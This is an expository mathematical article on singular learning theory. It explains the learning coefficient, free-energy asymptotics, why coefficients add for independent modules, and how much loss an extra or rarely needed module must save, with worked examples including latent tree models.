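# Additivity of the learning coefficient and the cost of an extra module

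## Bayesian complexity and the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient measures how complex a statistical model is in Bayesian inference. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded to study models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. In simple textbook models, the learning coefficient is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is usually smaller, and it can differ between two parameter settings of the same network that compute the same function. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold.

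Suppose two settings of a network's parameters solve a task equally well, but the second contains an extra component. The learning coefficient also bears on whether the second solution is more complex in the Bayesian sense, and by how much. For statistically independent models, the coefficients add. Parts of one network are seldom independent, so it is much less obvious how an extra part changes the network's coefficient.

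### The free energy

A model is a family of probability distributions $p(x\mid w)$, one for each parameter $w$ in a bounded region of $\mathbb{R}^d$. A Bayesian learner also has a prior density $\varphi(w)$, which spreads belief over the parameters before any data arrive. The observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ come independently from a distribution $q$ that the learner does not know. Write $L(w)$ for the expected log loss of parameter $w$, that is, the average of $-\log p(x\mid w)$ over $q$, and let $w_0$ be a parameter at which $L$ is smallest. The Kullback–Leibler function is the excess over that minimum:

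$$K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid w_0)}{p(x\mid w)}\right].$$

$K$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the best parameters. If the family contains $q$, $K(w)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p(\cdot\mid w)$, the standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model as a whole gave to the data, averaged over the prior, and the free energy is minus its logarithm:

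$$F_n = -\log \int \prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

If models A and B have equal prior probability, the posterior odds in favour of A are $e^{F_B-F_A}$. The model with lower free energy is therefore more probable, and a free energy gap of 7 gives odds of about 1,100 to 1.

Watanabe's central theorem says how $F_n$ grows with the amount of data. In the form that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives it,

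$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average log loss of the best parameter on the sample, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is a positive integer called the multiplicity, and the last term stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. The first term is lower for models that fit better, and the second is higher for more complex models. If one model has a learning coefficient 5 higher than another's but an expected loss 0.001 lower per observation, then, ignoring the smaller terms, the simpler model has the lower free energy until about 55,000 observations, and the better-fitting model has the lower free energy after that. When two models fit equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ is favored at large $n$. A difference of 1/2 in $\lambda$ multiplies the odds in its favor by $\sqrt n$, up to a constant factor, which is about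 a thousand at a million observations. Raising the other model's $m$ from 1 to 2 reduces those odds by a factor of only $\log n$, about 14 at the same sample size.

The same $\lambda$ also determines prediction error to leading order. In Levine's statement of the theorem, the Bayesian predictive distribution has an expected error of $\lambda/n$ on fresh data, to that order. These results are exact for Bayesian learning, but Levine treats it as an open question whether gradient descent, which is used to train networks, selects solutions in the same way.

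The theorem requires $K$ to be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. It also requires the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio inside the expectation above to be at most a constant times its mean. Levine states the theorem for families that contain $q$. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives the expansion around whichever parameter minimizes the divergence from $q$, so it makes sense to define $K$ as an excess over the best available parameter.

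The mean-square condition is more restrictive in that wider setting. If the family does not contain $q$, two parameters can tie for the best expected loss and still make different predictions. $K$ is then zero at both, but the log-likelihood ratio between them varies across observations, and their total losses over $n$ observations typically differ by order $\sqrt n$, which is much larger than $\log n$. So $\lambda$ is a good guide to solutions that make the same predictions, but a much poorer one to solutions that only have the same expected loss.

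### Volume, and three examples

The definition of $\lambda$ and $m$ is geometric. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior volume of the parameters with $K(w)<\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c>0$. A small $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, offer a reading in terms of information: when $m=1$, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a good parameter each time one halves an already small error tolerance.

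It is easy to see roughly why this volume controls the free energy. With $n$ observations, the likelihood of $w$ relative to $w_0$ is about $e^{-nK(w)}$. That factor is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and dies away quickly where $K$ is larger. The integral in the marginal likelihood is therefore about $V(1/n)$ times the likelihood at $w_0$, and minus the logarithm of $V(1/n)$ is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. (A real proof also has to control the random fluctuation of the sample around its average.)

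Three functions recur throughout the subject. In each case take a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$ or on the square $[-1,1]^2$.

For $K=w^2$, the condition $K<\varepsilon$ means $|w|<\varepsilon^{1/2}$. That is an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$.

For $K=w^4$, it means $|w|<\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$ and $m=1$. The valley floor is flatter and more of the line counts as nearly optimal.

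For $K=u^2v^2$, it means $|uv|<\delta$ with $\delta=\varepsilon^{1/2}$, a cross-shaped region around the two axes. In the quadrant where $u$ and $v$ are positive, every $v$ up to 1 qualifies if $u<\delta$, and beyond that only $v<\delta/u$ does. The area of the quadrant's piece is

$$\delta+\int_\delta^1\frac{\delta}{u}\,du=\delta\,\bigl(1+\log(1/\delta)\bigr),$$

which makes the total $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\bigl(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$. Hence $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, with the logarithm coming from the place where the arms of the cross meet.

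| $K$ | Share of the prior with $K<\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Share at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| $w^4$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 | 3.2% |
| $u^2v^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}\bigl(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$ | 1/2 | 2 | 0.79% |
| $u^2+v^2$ | $\tfrac{\pi}{4}\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 0.00008% |

The last row shows an ordinary two-parameter bowl for comparison. It has the same number of parameters as $u^2v^2$, but the volume of nearly optimal parameters is about ten thousand times smaller at this tolerance.

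There is a second definition, which gives the same pair and is often easier to calculate with. It uses the zeta function

$$\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^{-z}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

For small $z$ the integral is finite. As $z$ increases, the integrand blows up faster near the best parameters, until the integral diverges. The first value at which it does so, the smallest pole of $\zeta$, is $\lambda$, and the order of that pole is $m$. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, explains the agreement by rewriting $\zeta$ as an integral over the value $t$ that $K$ takes. The rate at which volume accumulates at level $t$ is, up to a constant and lower-order terms, $t^{\lambda-1}(\log(1/t))^{m-1}$, and

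$$\int_0^1 t^{-z}\,t^{\lambda-1}\bigl(\log(1/t)\bigr)^{m-1}dt=\frac{(m-1)!}{(\lambda-z)^m}.$$

The examples confirm this. If we leave out the constant prior density, the zeta function for $w^2$ is $2/(1-2z)$, which has a simple pole at $z = 1/2$. The zeta function for $u^2v^2$ is the square of this function, so it has a double pole at $z = 1/2$.

Lin also gives a rule for monomials in general. If $K$ is a product of powers $w_j^{k_j}$ and the prior is positive at the origin, then near the origin $\lambda$ is the smallest of the numbers $1/k_j$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain it. Lau and colleagues illustrate their definition with $w_1^2w_2^4$, for which only the flatter coordinate, $w_2$, determines the value $\lambda=1/4$.

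Other functions need a change of variables first. Substituting $v=us$ in $u^2+v^2$ gives $u^2(1+s^2)$, and the area element picks up a factor $|u|$. A factor $|u|^h$ changes $1/k$ to $(h+1)/k$, so $\lambda=(1+1)/2=1$, as in the table. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such a change of variables exists for every analytic $K$, but finding it can be hard. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that works for every polynomial in two variables. For large trained networks, researchers rely on sampling estimates instead.

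### Regular and singular models

*Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) defines a model as regular if it has a single best parameter, that parameter is in the interior of the parameter space, and the Fisher information matrix there is invertible. When the family contains $q$, the Fisher information is the matrix of second derivatives of $K$ at the best parameter, so the third condition means that $K$ curves upward in every direction. Near its minimum, $K$ is then approximately quadratic, and the set $K<\varepsilon$ is close to an ellipsoid whose radius in each direction is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. In $d$ dimensions, its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Hence $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, and each parameter adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to the free energy, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

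A singular model fails one of these conditions, and $\lambda$ can then drop below $d/2$. The simplest cause is a free direction in parameter space, along which the model's function does not change. If $K(u,v)=u^2$, the parameter $v$ is free and the coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1 for two effective parameters. Free directions are common in neural networks. In Levine's example, a weight matrix has a column of zeros. Whatever passes through that column has no effect, so the matching row of the preceding matrix can take any value.

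The learning coefficient can also be lower when there are no free directions. For example, $K=w^4$ has only one best parameter, but its coefficient is half that of $K=w^2$ because its second derivative is zero at the minimum.

Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves a bound that covers this kind of flatness in polynomial neural networks (networks whose activation functions are powers). Let $d$ be the number of parameters left after discounting the symmetries of the architecture. Suppose that, at a parameter in the interior of the region, the architecture has not degenerated and the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank $r<d$. Then the coefficient is at most $(d+r)/4$, which is strictly below $d/2$. With $d=10$ and $r=8$, the bound is 4.5 instead of 5. Graziani also shows that some irregularities do not lower the coefficient,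 because it depends on the shape of $K$ in parameter space. Where the set of functions that a network can compute crosses itself, the coefficient keeps its ordinary value as long as the derivative has full rank at every parameter that gives the function.

The learning coefficient also depends on the true distribution. Suzuki and colleagues calculate it for a model of test results in which the probability that respondent $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends on $a_j(\theta_i-b_j)$. Here $\theta_i$ is the respondent's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong respondents from weak ones. With ten questions and twenty respondents, the model has 39 parameters once one ability is fixed at zero, so a regular model of that size would have $\lambda=19.5$. If the true abilities differ and every question discriminates,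 their formula gives 19, which is lower by a half because the parameters can be rescaled together without changing the probabilities. If every answer is really a coin flip, the coefficient is 5.

### Local and global coefficients

The local learning coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$ comes from the same volume calculation as $\lambda$, but in a small ball around one parameter $w^*$ instead of the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues define it at any local minimum of the loss, using the excess loss $L(w)-L(w^*)$, even if a distant parameter has lower loss. Restricting the marginal likelihood to the ball gives a local free energy in which $\lambda(w^*)$ is the coefficient of $\log n$.

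The global coefficient is the minimum of the local ones over all the best parameters, because the total near-optimal volume is a sum of contributions from different places, and the contribution with the smallest exponent dominates as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For example, $K(w)=(w+1)^2(w-1)^4$ has perfect solutions at $-1$ and $1$. Near $-1$ the second factor is nearly constant, so $K$ behaves like a multiple of $(w+1)^2$ and the local coefficient is 1/2. Near $1$ it behaves like a multiple of $(w-1)^4$, so the local coefficient is 1/4, which is also the global coefficient. The share of posterior probability near $-1$ falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$.

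When two points have the same $\lambda$, the one with the larger multiplicity dominates because it has more volume near it. The function $u^2v^2$ vanishes on the two axes, where the origin has the pair $(1/2,2)$ and every other point has $(1/2,1)$.

In the test model, parameters that all predict coin flips can have very different local learning coefficients. When every discrimination is zero, abilities have no influence on the answers and the local coefficient is 5. The model also predicts coin flips when a question has nonzero discrimination but its difficulty and everyone's ability have the same value. The formula of Suzuki and colleagues then gives 14.5. The difference of 9.5 is half a unit for each of the nineteen adjustable abilities, which the data constrain as soon as one question discriminates. So it can be misleading to speak of *the* complexity of a function, because the local coefficient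 depends on how the parameters compute that function.

### Comparing functions

$K$ is rarely simple enough to integrate directly, so most calculations replace it with a simpler function. Lin states the rule that permits this. If $f$ and $g$ are non-negative analytic functions and $cf\le g$ for some constant $c>0$, then the learning coefficient of $f$ is at most that of $g$. This holds because $f<\varepsilon/c$ wherever $g<\varepsilon$, so the volume where $g<\varepsilon$ is at most the volume where $f<\varepsilon/c$, and rescaling $\varepsilon$ by a constant does not change the exponents. Applying the inequality in both directions shows that functions bounded by constant multiples of each other have the same $\lambda$ and the same $m$.

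Strictly, Lin's inequality compares pairs $(\lambda,m)$, where a pair is larger if its $\lambda$ is larger, or if the $\lambda$s are equal and its $m$ is smaller. For example, adding $u^2$ to $u^2v^2$ gives $u^2(1+v^2)$, which lies between $u^2$ and $2u^2$ on the square. This raises the pair from $(1/2,2)$ to $(1/2,1)$ without changing $\lambda$.

This rule lets one drop most of the probability theory. If a network with output $f_w(x)$ can represent the truth and the data have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then $K$ is the mean squared difference between $f_w$ and $f_{w_0}$, divided by $2\sigma^2$. The noise level changes $K$ only by a constant factor, so it does not affect $\lambda$. The same simplification applies to models of discrete data whose true probabilities are all positive. Lin shows that, near the best parameters, $K$ for these models lies between two constant multiples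 of the summed squared errors in the predicted probabilities.

The rule is limited because $\lambda$ does not change when a function is multiplied by a positive constant. For example, $w^2$ and $10^{-12}w^2$ have the same coefficient, although a learner would need on the order of a trillion observations before the second began to constrain $w$.

Lin often works with an ideal, roughly the collection of functions that a list $f_1,\dots,f_r$ generates, and defines its threshold through the integral of $(f_1^2+\dots+f_r^2)^{-z/2}$. Because the exponent is $-z/2$ rather than $-z$, the threshold of the ideal is $2\lambda$ when $K$ is comparable to the sum of squares, so confusing it with the learning coefficient $\lambda$ causes an error of a factor of two. For example, when $K=w^2$, the ideal generated by $w$ has threshold 1, and the learning coefficient is 1/2. Graziani uses the same convention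 and halves the result at the end. Both write $\theta$ for the multiplicity.

### Modules and their cost

A module is a group of parameters that computes one identifiable part of a model's function. A module is used by ablation if removing it, with every other parameter held fixed, changes the model's output. The definition requires removal because, as Levine cautions, a quantity that can be read from a network's internal activity may only be correlated with what the network does, and showing that the network uses it takes an intervention. A module is necessary if no setting of the other parameters reaches the same loss without it. A module can be used by ablation without being necessary. For example, if two components each supply half of an output, both are used by ablation, but neither is necessary if the other could supply the whole output after some adjustment.

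The marginal cost $\Delta\lambda$ of a module is the learning coefficient of the model with the module minus that of the model without it. It is enough to compare the two models only when both can reach the same loss. If the module is necessary, the first term of the free energy also differs, by an amount proportional to $n$, which exceeds any multiple of $\log n$ given enough data.

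## Why coefficients add for independent models

The amount a module adds to a model's learning coefficient is easiest to find when the module is statistically independent of the rest of the model. It is then the module's own learning coefficient, whatever the rest contains.

Suppose that each observation has two parts, $x$ and $y$. One model predicts $x$ with parameters $w_1$, and another predicts $y$ with parameters $w_2$. Together they form a single model with parameters $(w_1,w_2)$, and the sum rule applies to it under three conditions:

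- The likelihood factorizes: $p(x,y\mid w_1,w_2)=p_1(x\mid w_1)\,p_2(y\mid w_2)$.
- The parameters are disjoint, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ share no coordinate, and any value of $w_1$ can occur with any value of $w_2$.
- The prior factorizes: $\varphi(w_1,w_2)=\varphi_1(w_1)\,\varphi_2(w_2)$.

Then

$$K=K_1+K_2,\qquad \lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2,\qquad m=m_1+m_2-1.$$

Lin proves the rule for ideals, where each threshold is twice the learning coefficient. Halving both sides gives the version above.

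The equation for $K$ follows from taking logarithms. If $(w_1^0,w_2^0)$ is a best parameter, then

$$K(w_1,w_2)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_1(x\mid w_1^0)}{p_1(x\mid w_1)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_2(y\mid w_2^0)}{p_2(y\mid w_2)}\right]=K_1(w_1)+K_2(w_2).$$

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when $x$ and $y$ are correlated. So $x$ and $y$ do not have to be independent in the data, as long as the model treats them as independent. If they are correlated, the model cannot represent the true distribution, and the free energy expansion needs a further assumption, such as the one in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that all the best parameters give the same distribution. The combined model satisfies this assumption if both of its parts do.

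The same argument applies if the models make their predictions from an input. Two networks that receive the same input satisfy the conditions if they have separate weights, separate outputs and independent priors. The conditions fail if two circuits add their results into one output, because the likelihood no longer factorizes.

### Proof from the marginal likelihood

Under the three conditions, the integral in the marginal likelihood splits into an integral over $w_1$ times an integral over $w_2$. The free energies therefore add exactly, for every data set and every sample size:

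$$F_n=F_n^{(1)}+F_n^{(2)}.$$

To get from there to the coefficients, Lin works with the integral in which $nK$ replaces the random log-likelihood ratio:

$$Z(n)=\iint e^{-nK_1(w_1)-nK_2(w_2)}\,\varphi_1\varphi_2\,dw_1dw_2=Z_1(n)\,Z_2(n).$$

Each factor has the expansion

$$\log Z_i(n)=-\lambda_i\log n+(m_i-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

Adding the two gives

$$\log Z(n)=-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\log n+(m_1+m_2-2)\log\log n+O(1).$$

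The combined model's expansion has the same form, with coefficients $\lambda$ and $m-1$. Since $\log n$ and $\log\log n$ grow at different rates, their coefficients must match separately, so $\lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ and $m-1=m_1+m_2-2$.

By repeating the argument, we get the rule for $k$ modules:

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i,\qquad m=1+\sum_{i=1}^k(m_i-1).$$

A module with multiplicity 1 therefore leaves the multiplicity of the whole unchanged.

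The condition on the prior is stricter than necessary for the coefficients to add. Lin shows that multiplying the prior density by a smooth positive function changes neither $\lambda$ nor $m$. A prior that mildly correlates $w_1$ with $w_2$ therefore gives the same coefficients, although the free energies no longer add exactly. Restricting the region of allowed parameters, however, can change the coefficients. In Lin's example, the function $xy^2$ has coefficient 2/3 on the triangle $0\le x\le y$ and 1/2 on the triangle $0\le y\le x$. Forcing two parameters to be equal is an extreme restriction. With $a=b$, the function $a^2+b^2$ becomes $2a^2$, and its coefficient falls from 1 to 1/2.

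### Proof from volumes

The algebra gives the right multiplicity, but it doesn't show why there is a $-1$ in the formula. The volume definition makes this clearer.

A pair of parameters is nearly optimal if $K_1+K_2<\varepsilon$, so the two models have a joint error budget. If $K_1$ uses up an amount $s$, then $K_2$ has to stay below $\varepsilon-s$. As in the calculation of the zeta function, the rate at which prior volume accumulates at a small level $t$ of $K_i$ is approximately

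$$v_i(t)\approx c_i\,t^{\lambda_i-1}\bigl(\log(1/t)\bigr)^{m_i-1}.$$

To find the density for the combined model, we add up all the ways of splitting the budget, which gives a convolution:

$$v(t)=\int_0^t v_1(s)\,v_2(t-s)\,ds.$$

Now substitute $s=tu$, so that $u$ is the share of the budget that goes to the first model. The two powers of $t$ and the factor $t$ from $ds$ combine into $t^{\lambda_1+\lambda_2-1}$. The logarithms become $\log(1/t)+\log(1/u)$ and $\log(1/t)+\log(1/(1-u))$. For small $t$, the $\log(1/t)$ terms dominate, and we can take them out of the integral:

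$$v(t)\approx c_1c_2\,t^{\lambda_1+\lambda_2-1}\bigl(\log(1/t)\bigr)^{(m_1-1)+(m_2-1)}\int_0^1u^{\lambda_1-1}(1-u)^{\lambda_2-1}\,du.$$

The remaining integral is finite because both coefficients are positive, so it only changes the constant. The two models contribute $m_1-1$ and $m_2-1$ logarithmic factors, and splitting the budget adds none. The multiplicity is defined as one more than the total number of these factors, so it is $m_1+m_2-1$.

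The two-parameter bowl $u^2+v^2$ is a good check. On $[-1,1]$, the share of the prior with $u^2<t$ is $t^{1/2}$, so $u^2$ and $v^2$ each have density $\tfrac12t^{-1/2}$. The integral over the split is $\pi$, which gives $v(t)=\pi/4$ and a volume of $\tfrac{\pi}{4}\varepsilon$. This is the share of the square covered by a disc of radius $\varepsilon^{1/2}$.

The two proofs are closely related because, as Lin explains, $Z(n)$ is the Laplace transform of $v(t)$, and the Laplace transform turns a convolution into a product.

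### Adding and multiplying the functions

The product $K_1K_2$ follows a different rule. Lin proves that its coefficient is the smaller of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Its multiplicity is that of the smaller coefficient if the two differ, and $m_1+m_2$ if they are equal.

The proof uses the zeta function, which for the product $K_1K_2$ is $\zeta_1(z)\zeta_2(z)$ because $(K_1K_2)^{-z}=K_1^{-z}K_2^{-z}$. As $z$ increases, $\zeta_1(z)\zeta_2(z)$ diverges as soon as either factor does, and if both diverge at the same point, the orders of their poles add.

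| $K_1$ | $K_2$ | $(\lambda,m)$ for $K_1+K_2$ | $(\lambda,m)$ for $K_1K_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2$ | $v^2$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1/2,2)$ |
| $u^2$ | $w^4$ | $(3/4,1)$ | $(1/4,1)$ |
| $a^2$ | $u^2v^2$ | $(1,2)$ | $(1/2,3)$ |

The sum is zero only where both functions are zero, whereas the product is zero wherever either one is. Independent tasks give a sum because the combined model has excess loss unless it gets both tasks right. A product appears when one parameter can cancel the effect of another. For example, if a model's error is $uv$, then $K=u^2v^2$, and setting either weight to zero removes the error.

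Adding the $K$ functions is easily confused with multiplying them, partly because the likelihood is a product even though $K$ is a sum, and partly because geometers say that thresholds add "over products". Jaudon (2026) proves such a theorem in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, where the products are products of spaces. A point in the product of two parameter spaces is a pair $(w_1,w_2)$, and the pair is optimal when both members are, so the theorem corresponds to adding the $K$ functions.

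Jaudon's proof counts dimensions instead of evaluating integrals. A jet of order $r$ is a parametrized curve truncated after the $r$th power of its parameter. In a $d$-dimensional space, let $D_r$ be the dimension of the set of order-$r$ jets along which the defining function vanishes up to order $r$. Jaudon shows that the threshold equals $d-D_r/(r+1)$ for infinitely many $r$, and that some $r$ works for both spaces and their product. A jet in the product space is a pair of jets, one from each space, so $d$ and $D_r$ both add, and therefore the threshold does too.

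Some versions of the sum rule in algebraic geometry have a cap. For complex functions $f$ and $g$ of separate variables, *Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* (2008) gives the threshold of $f+g$ as the smaller of 1 and the sum of the two thresholds. Complex values can cancel, so $f+g$ can vanish where neither $f$ nor $g$ does. The rule has no cap when both functions are required to vanish, and *Mobile Product and Zariski decomposition* (2013) quotes that version from Demailly and Kollár.

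The cap does not affect learning coefficients, because $K_1$ and $K_2$ are never negative and so cannot cancel. In Jaudon's examples, $x^2+y^2+z^2$ has a real threshold of 3/2, as the sum rule predicts, but a complex threshold of 1. Reversing the sign of $z^2$ allows cancellation over the real numbers too, which lowers the real threshold to 1.

### An example with three modules

Take three modules with $K_1=a^2$, $K_2=u^2v^2$ and $K_3=w^4$. Their pairs $(\lambda,m)$ are $(1/2,1)$, $(1/2,2)$ and $(1/4,1)$. For the combined model,

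$$\lambda=\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac54,\qquad m=1+0+1+0=2.$$

With a million observations, $\log n$ is 13.8 and $\log\log n$ is 2.6. The complexity terms of the free energy are then

$$\tfrac54\log n-\log\log n\approx17.3-2.6=14.6\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. A regular model with the same four parameters would have $\lambda=2$ and a penalty of 27.6 nats. Multiplying the three functions by mistake would give $\lambda=1/4$ and only 3.5 nats.

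The figure of 14.6 leaves out the bounded term, which we can calculate for this example, apart from the random fluctuation of the sample. *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models* (Drton, Lin and colleagues, 2014) shows that the integral for $u^2v^2$ on the unit square approaches $\tfrac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,n^{-1/2}\log n$. The integrals for $a^2$ and $w^4$ are standard. With uniform priors on $[-1,1]$, the values of $-\log Z_i$ at a million observations are about 7.0, 5.0 and 3.6 nats, a total of 15.5, so the bounded term adds about 0.9 nats.

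The same structure occurs in a statistical model that Drton and colleagues consider, where two observed variables are linked only through a hidden one. If the two are in fact uncorrelated, $K$ is comparable to the squared errors in the two variances plus a term $u^2v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the correlations with the hidden variable. The sum rule gives $\lambda=3/2$ and $m=2$.

More generally, suppose the parameters fall into $g$ separate groups and $K$ is a sum with one term per group, each the squared product of that group's parameters. Each group adds 1/2 to the coefficient however many parameters it has, so $\lambda=g/2$. With $d$ parameters in total, the multiplicity is $d-g+1$. Such functions belong to a class that *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (2011) calls quasi-regular. The paper proves that quasi-regular models behave like regular ones in Bayesian estimation,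 although their maximum likelihood errors generally differ.

### How much loss a module must save

Additivity lets us judge each module on its own. If we replace a module for predicting $y$ with a fixed distribution that has no adjustable parameters, the rest of the model stays the same, so its free energy cancels when we compare the two models. The difference in their learning coefficients, $\Delta\lambda$, is then the module's own coefficient.

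Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the module lowers the expected loss per observation. Over $n$ observations it saves about $n\delta$ nats, and its complexity costs about $\Delta\lambda\log n$. Ignoring the smaller terms, the model with the module has the lower free energy when

$$\delta>\frac{\Delta\lambda\,\log n}{n}.$$

The threshold is how much a module must reduce the loss per observation to justify its added complexity. For a module with $\Delta\lambda=10$, it is about $1.4\times10^{-4}$ nats per observation with a million observations and $2.1\times10^{-7}$ with a billion. So with enough data, a large coefficient is a serious obstacle only for modules that barely reduce the loss.

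If $\delta=0$, nothing offsets the penalty for the extra module, and the posterior odds against it grow like $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, up to a constant factor and powers of $\log n$.

Ten optional modules give 1,024 possible models. If the modules are independent of one another and the learner's prior includes or leaves out each one independently, ten comparisons, one for each module, determine the posterior probability of all 1,024. Whether one module is worth including does not depend on which others are present. Without additivity this shortcut can fail, because the amount a module adds to the learning coefficient can then depend on the other modules in the model.

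### Modules that are rarely needed

Some modules matter for only a small fraction of the data. Suppose that a module affects predictions on a fraction $p$ of observations and has no effect on the others. If $K_2$ is its excess loss on a relevant observation, then the average over all observations is

$$K=K_1+p\,K_2.$$

The constant $p$ does not affect the coefficient, so the module adds the full $\lambda_2$ however rare it is, provided that $p$ is not zero. At a finite sample size, however, the module's factor in the marginal likelihood is

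$$\int e^{-npK_2(w_2)}\,\varphi_2(w_2)\,dw_2=Z_2(pn).$$

This is the integral for an ordinary module with $pn$ observations instead of $n$. The complexity cost is therefore about

$$\lambda_2\log(pn)=\lambda_2\log n-\lambda_2\log(1/p).$$

The reduction $\lambda_2\log(1/p)$ does not grow with $n$, so it belongs to the bounded term in the asymptotic theory. It can still be large. With $p=10^{-3}$ and a million observations, only about a thousand observations are relevant to the module. Since $\log 10^3$ is half of $\log 10^6$, the module's complexity term is half that of a module that is always relevant.

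The saving also shrinks, and by much more. If the module saves $s$ nats on each relevant observation, it saves about $pns$ in total, so it lowers the free energy when

$$s>\frac{\lambda_2\log(pn)}{pn}.$$

The table compares two modules with coefficient 10, one relevant to every observation and the other to one in a thousand.

| Observations | Complexity cost if always relevant (nats) | Complexity cost if $p=10^{-3}$ (nats) | Saving needed per observation if always relevant (nats) | Saving needed per relevant observation if $p=10^{-3}$ (nats) |
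|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 115 | 46 | 0.0012 | 0.46 |
| $10^6$ | 138 | 69 | 0.00014 | 0.069 |
| $10^9$ | 207 | 138 | 0.0000002 | 0.00014 |

Rarity makes a module harder to justify, even though it lowers the total penalty for including it. At a million observations, the rare module's penalty is half as large, but the module has to be 500 times as useful on each occasion to offset it.

This calculation requires $pn$ to be fairly large, because the expansion is unreliable when only a handful of observations test the module. It also assumes that the model doesn't have to learn when the module applies. If the module has parameters that detect relevant inputs, setting them wrongly can cause errors on the other inputs as well. Far more than $pn$ observations then constrain those parameters, so they don't get the full reduction.

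### Latent tree models

Statisticians use the sum rule to break difficult models into manageable blocks. In a latent tree model, for example, the leaves of the tree are observed variables and the inner nodes are hidden variables. When some of the leaves are uncorrelated, many settings of the hidden part fit equally well and the model is singular.

Zwiernik (2010), in *An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models*, calculates the coefficients for trees of binary variables, assuming that the model can match the observed frequencies exactly once the sample is large enough. He first changes coordinates so that each leaf's mean has its own parameter. Each mean contributes a simple squared error, so in a tree with $\ell$ leaves the means contribute $\ell/2$ to the coefficient, and the coefficient of the remaining part is added to this.

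The two groups of parameters overlap when the root of the tree is a leaf, because the root's mean parameter also appears in a factor multiplying the remaining terms. Near the best parameters this factor lies between two positive constants, so Zwiernik can replace it by 1 without changing the coefficient. The groups can then be treated as disjoint.

Zwiernik next divides the tree into blocks of isolated edges and blocks of connected, correlated leaves. An edge is isolated if no two leaves on opposite sides of it are correlated. Zwiernik shows that one can treat the blocks' parameters as disjoint, so their coefficients add. With $b$ blocks, the multiplicity is the sum of the blocks' multiplicities minus $b-1$, as in the rule for $k$ modules.

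The effect is large even for a tree with four leaves and two hidden nodes, which has eleven parameters. If all the leaves are correlated, Zwiernik's formula gives $\lambda=11/2$, the same as for a regular model. If all the leaves are independent, the four means contribute 2 and the other seven parameters together contribute only 1, so $\lambda=3$. At a million observations, the leading penalty is 41 nats instead of 76.

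Drton and colleagues apply the same approach to Gaussian variables, where the correlation between two leaves is the product of the correlations along the path that joins them. Suppose that leaves 1 and 2 hang from hidden node $a$, that leaves 3 and 4 hang from hidden node $b$, and that an edge joins $a$ to $b$. If only leaves 1 and 2 are correlated, the coefficient has three parts:

- The four variances contribute $4\times\tfrac12=2$.
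- The correlation between leaves 1 and 2 puts one constraint on two edge parameters, which contributes 1/2.
- The other three edges, with correlations $r$, $s$ and $t$, contribute the coefficient of $r^2s^2+r^2t^2+s^2t^2$, which is 3/4.

The total is 13/4, compared with 9/2 for a regular model with nine parameters. The 3/4 comes from the volume of the region where all three edge parameters are below $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The function is below $\varepsilon$ there, up to a constant, and the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. The sum rule applies only between blocks. It cannot divide this 3/4 among the three edges within a block, because each edge parameter appears in products with the others.

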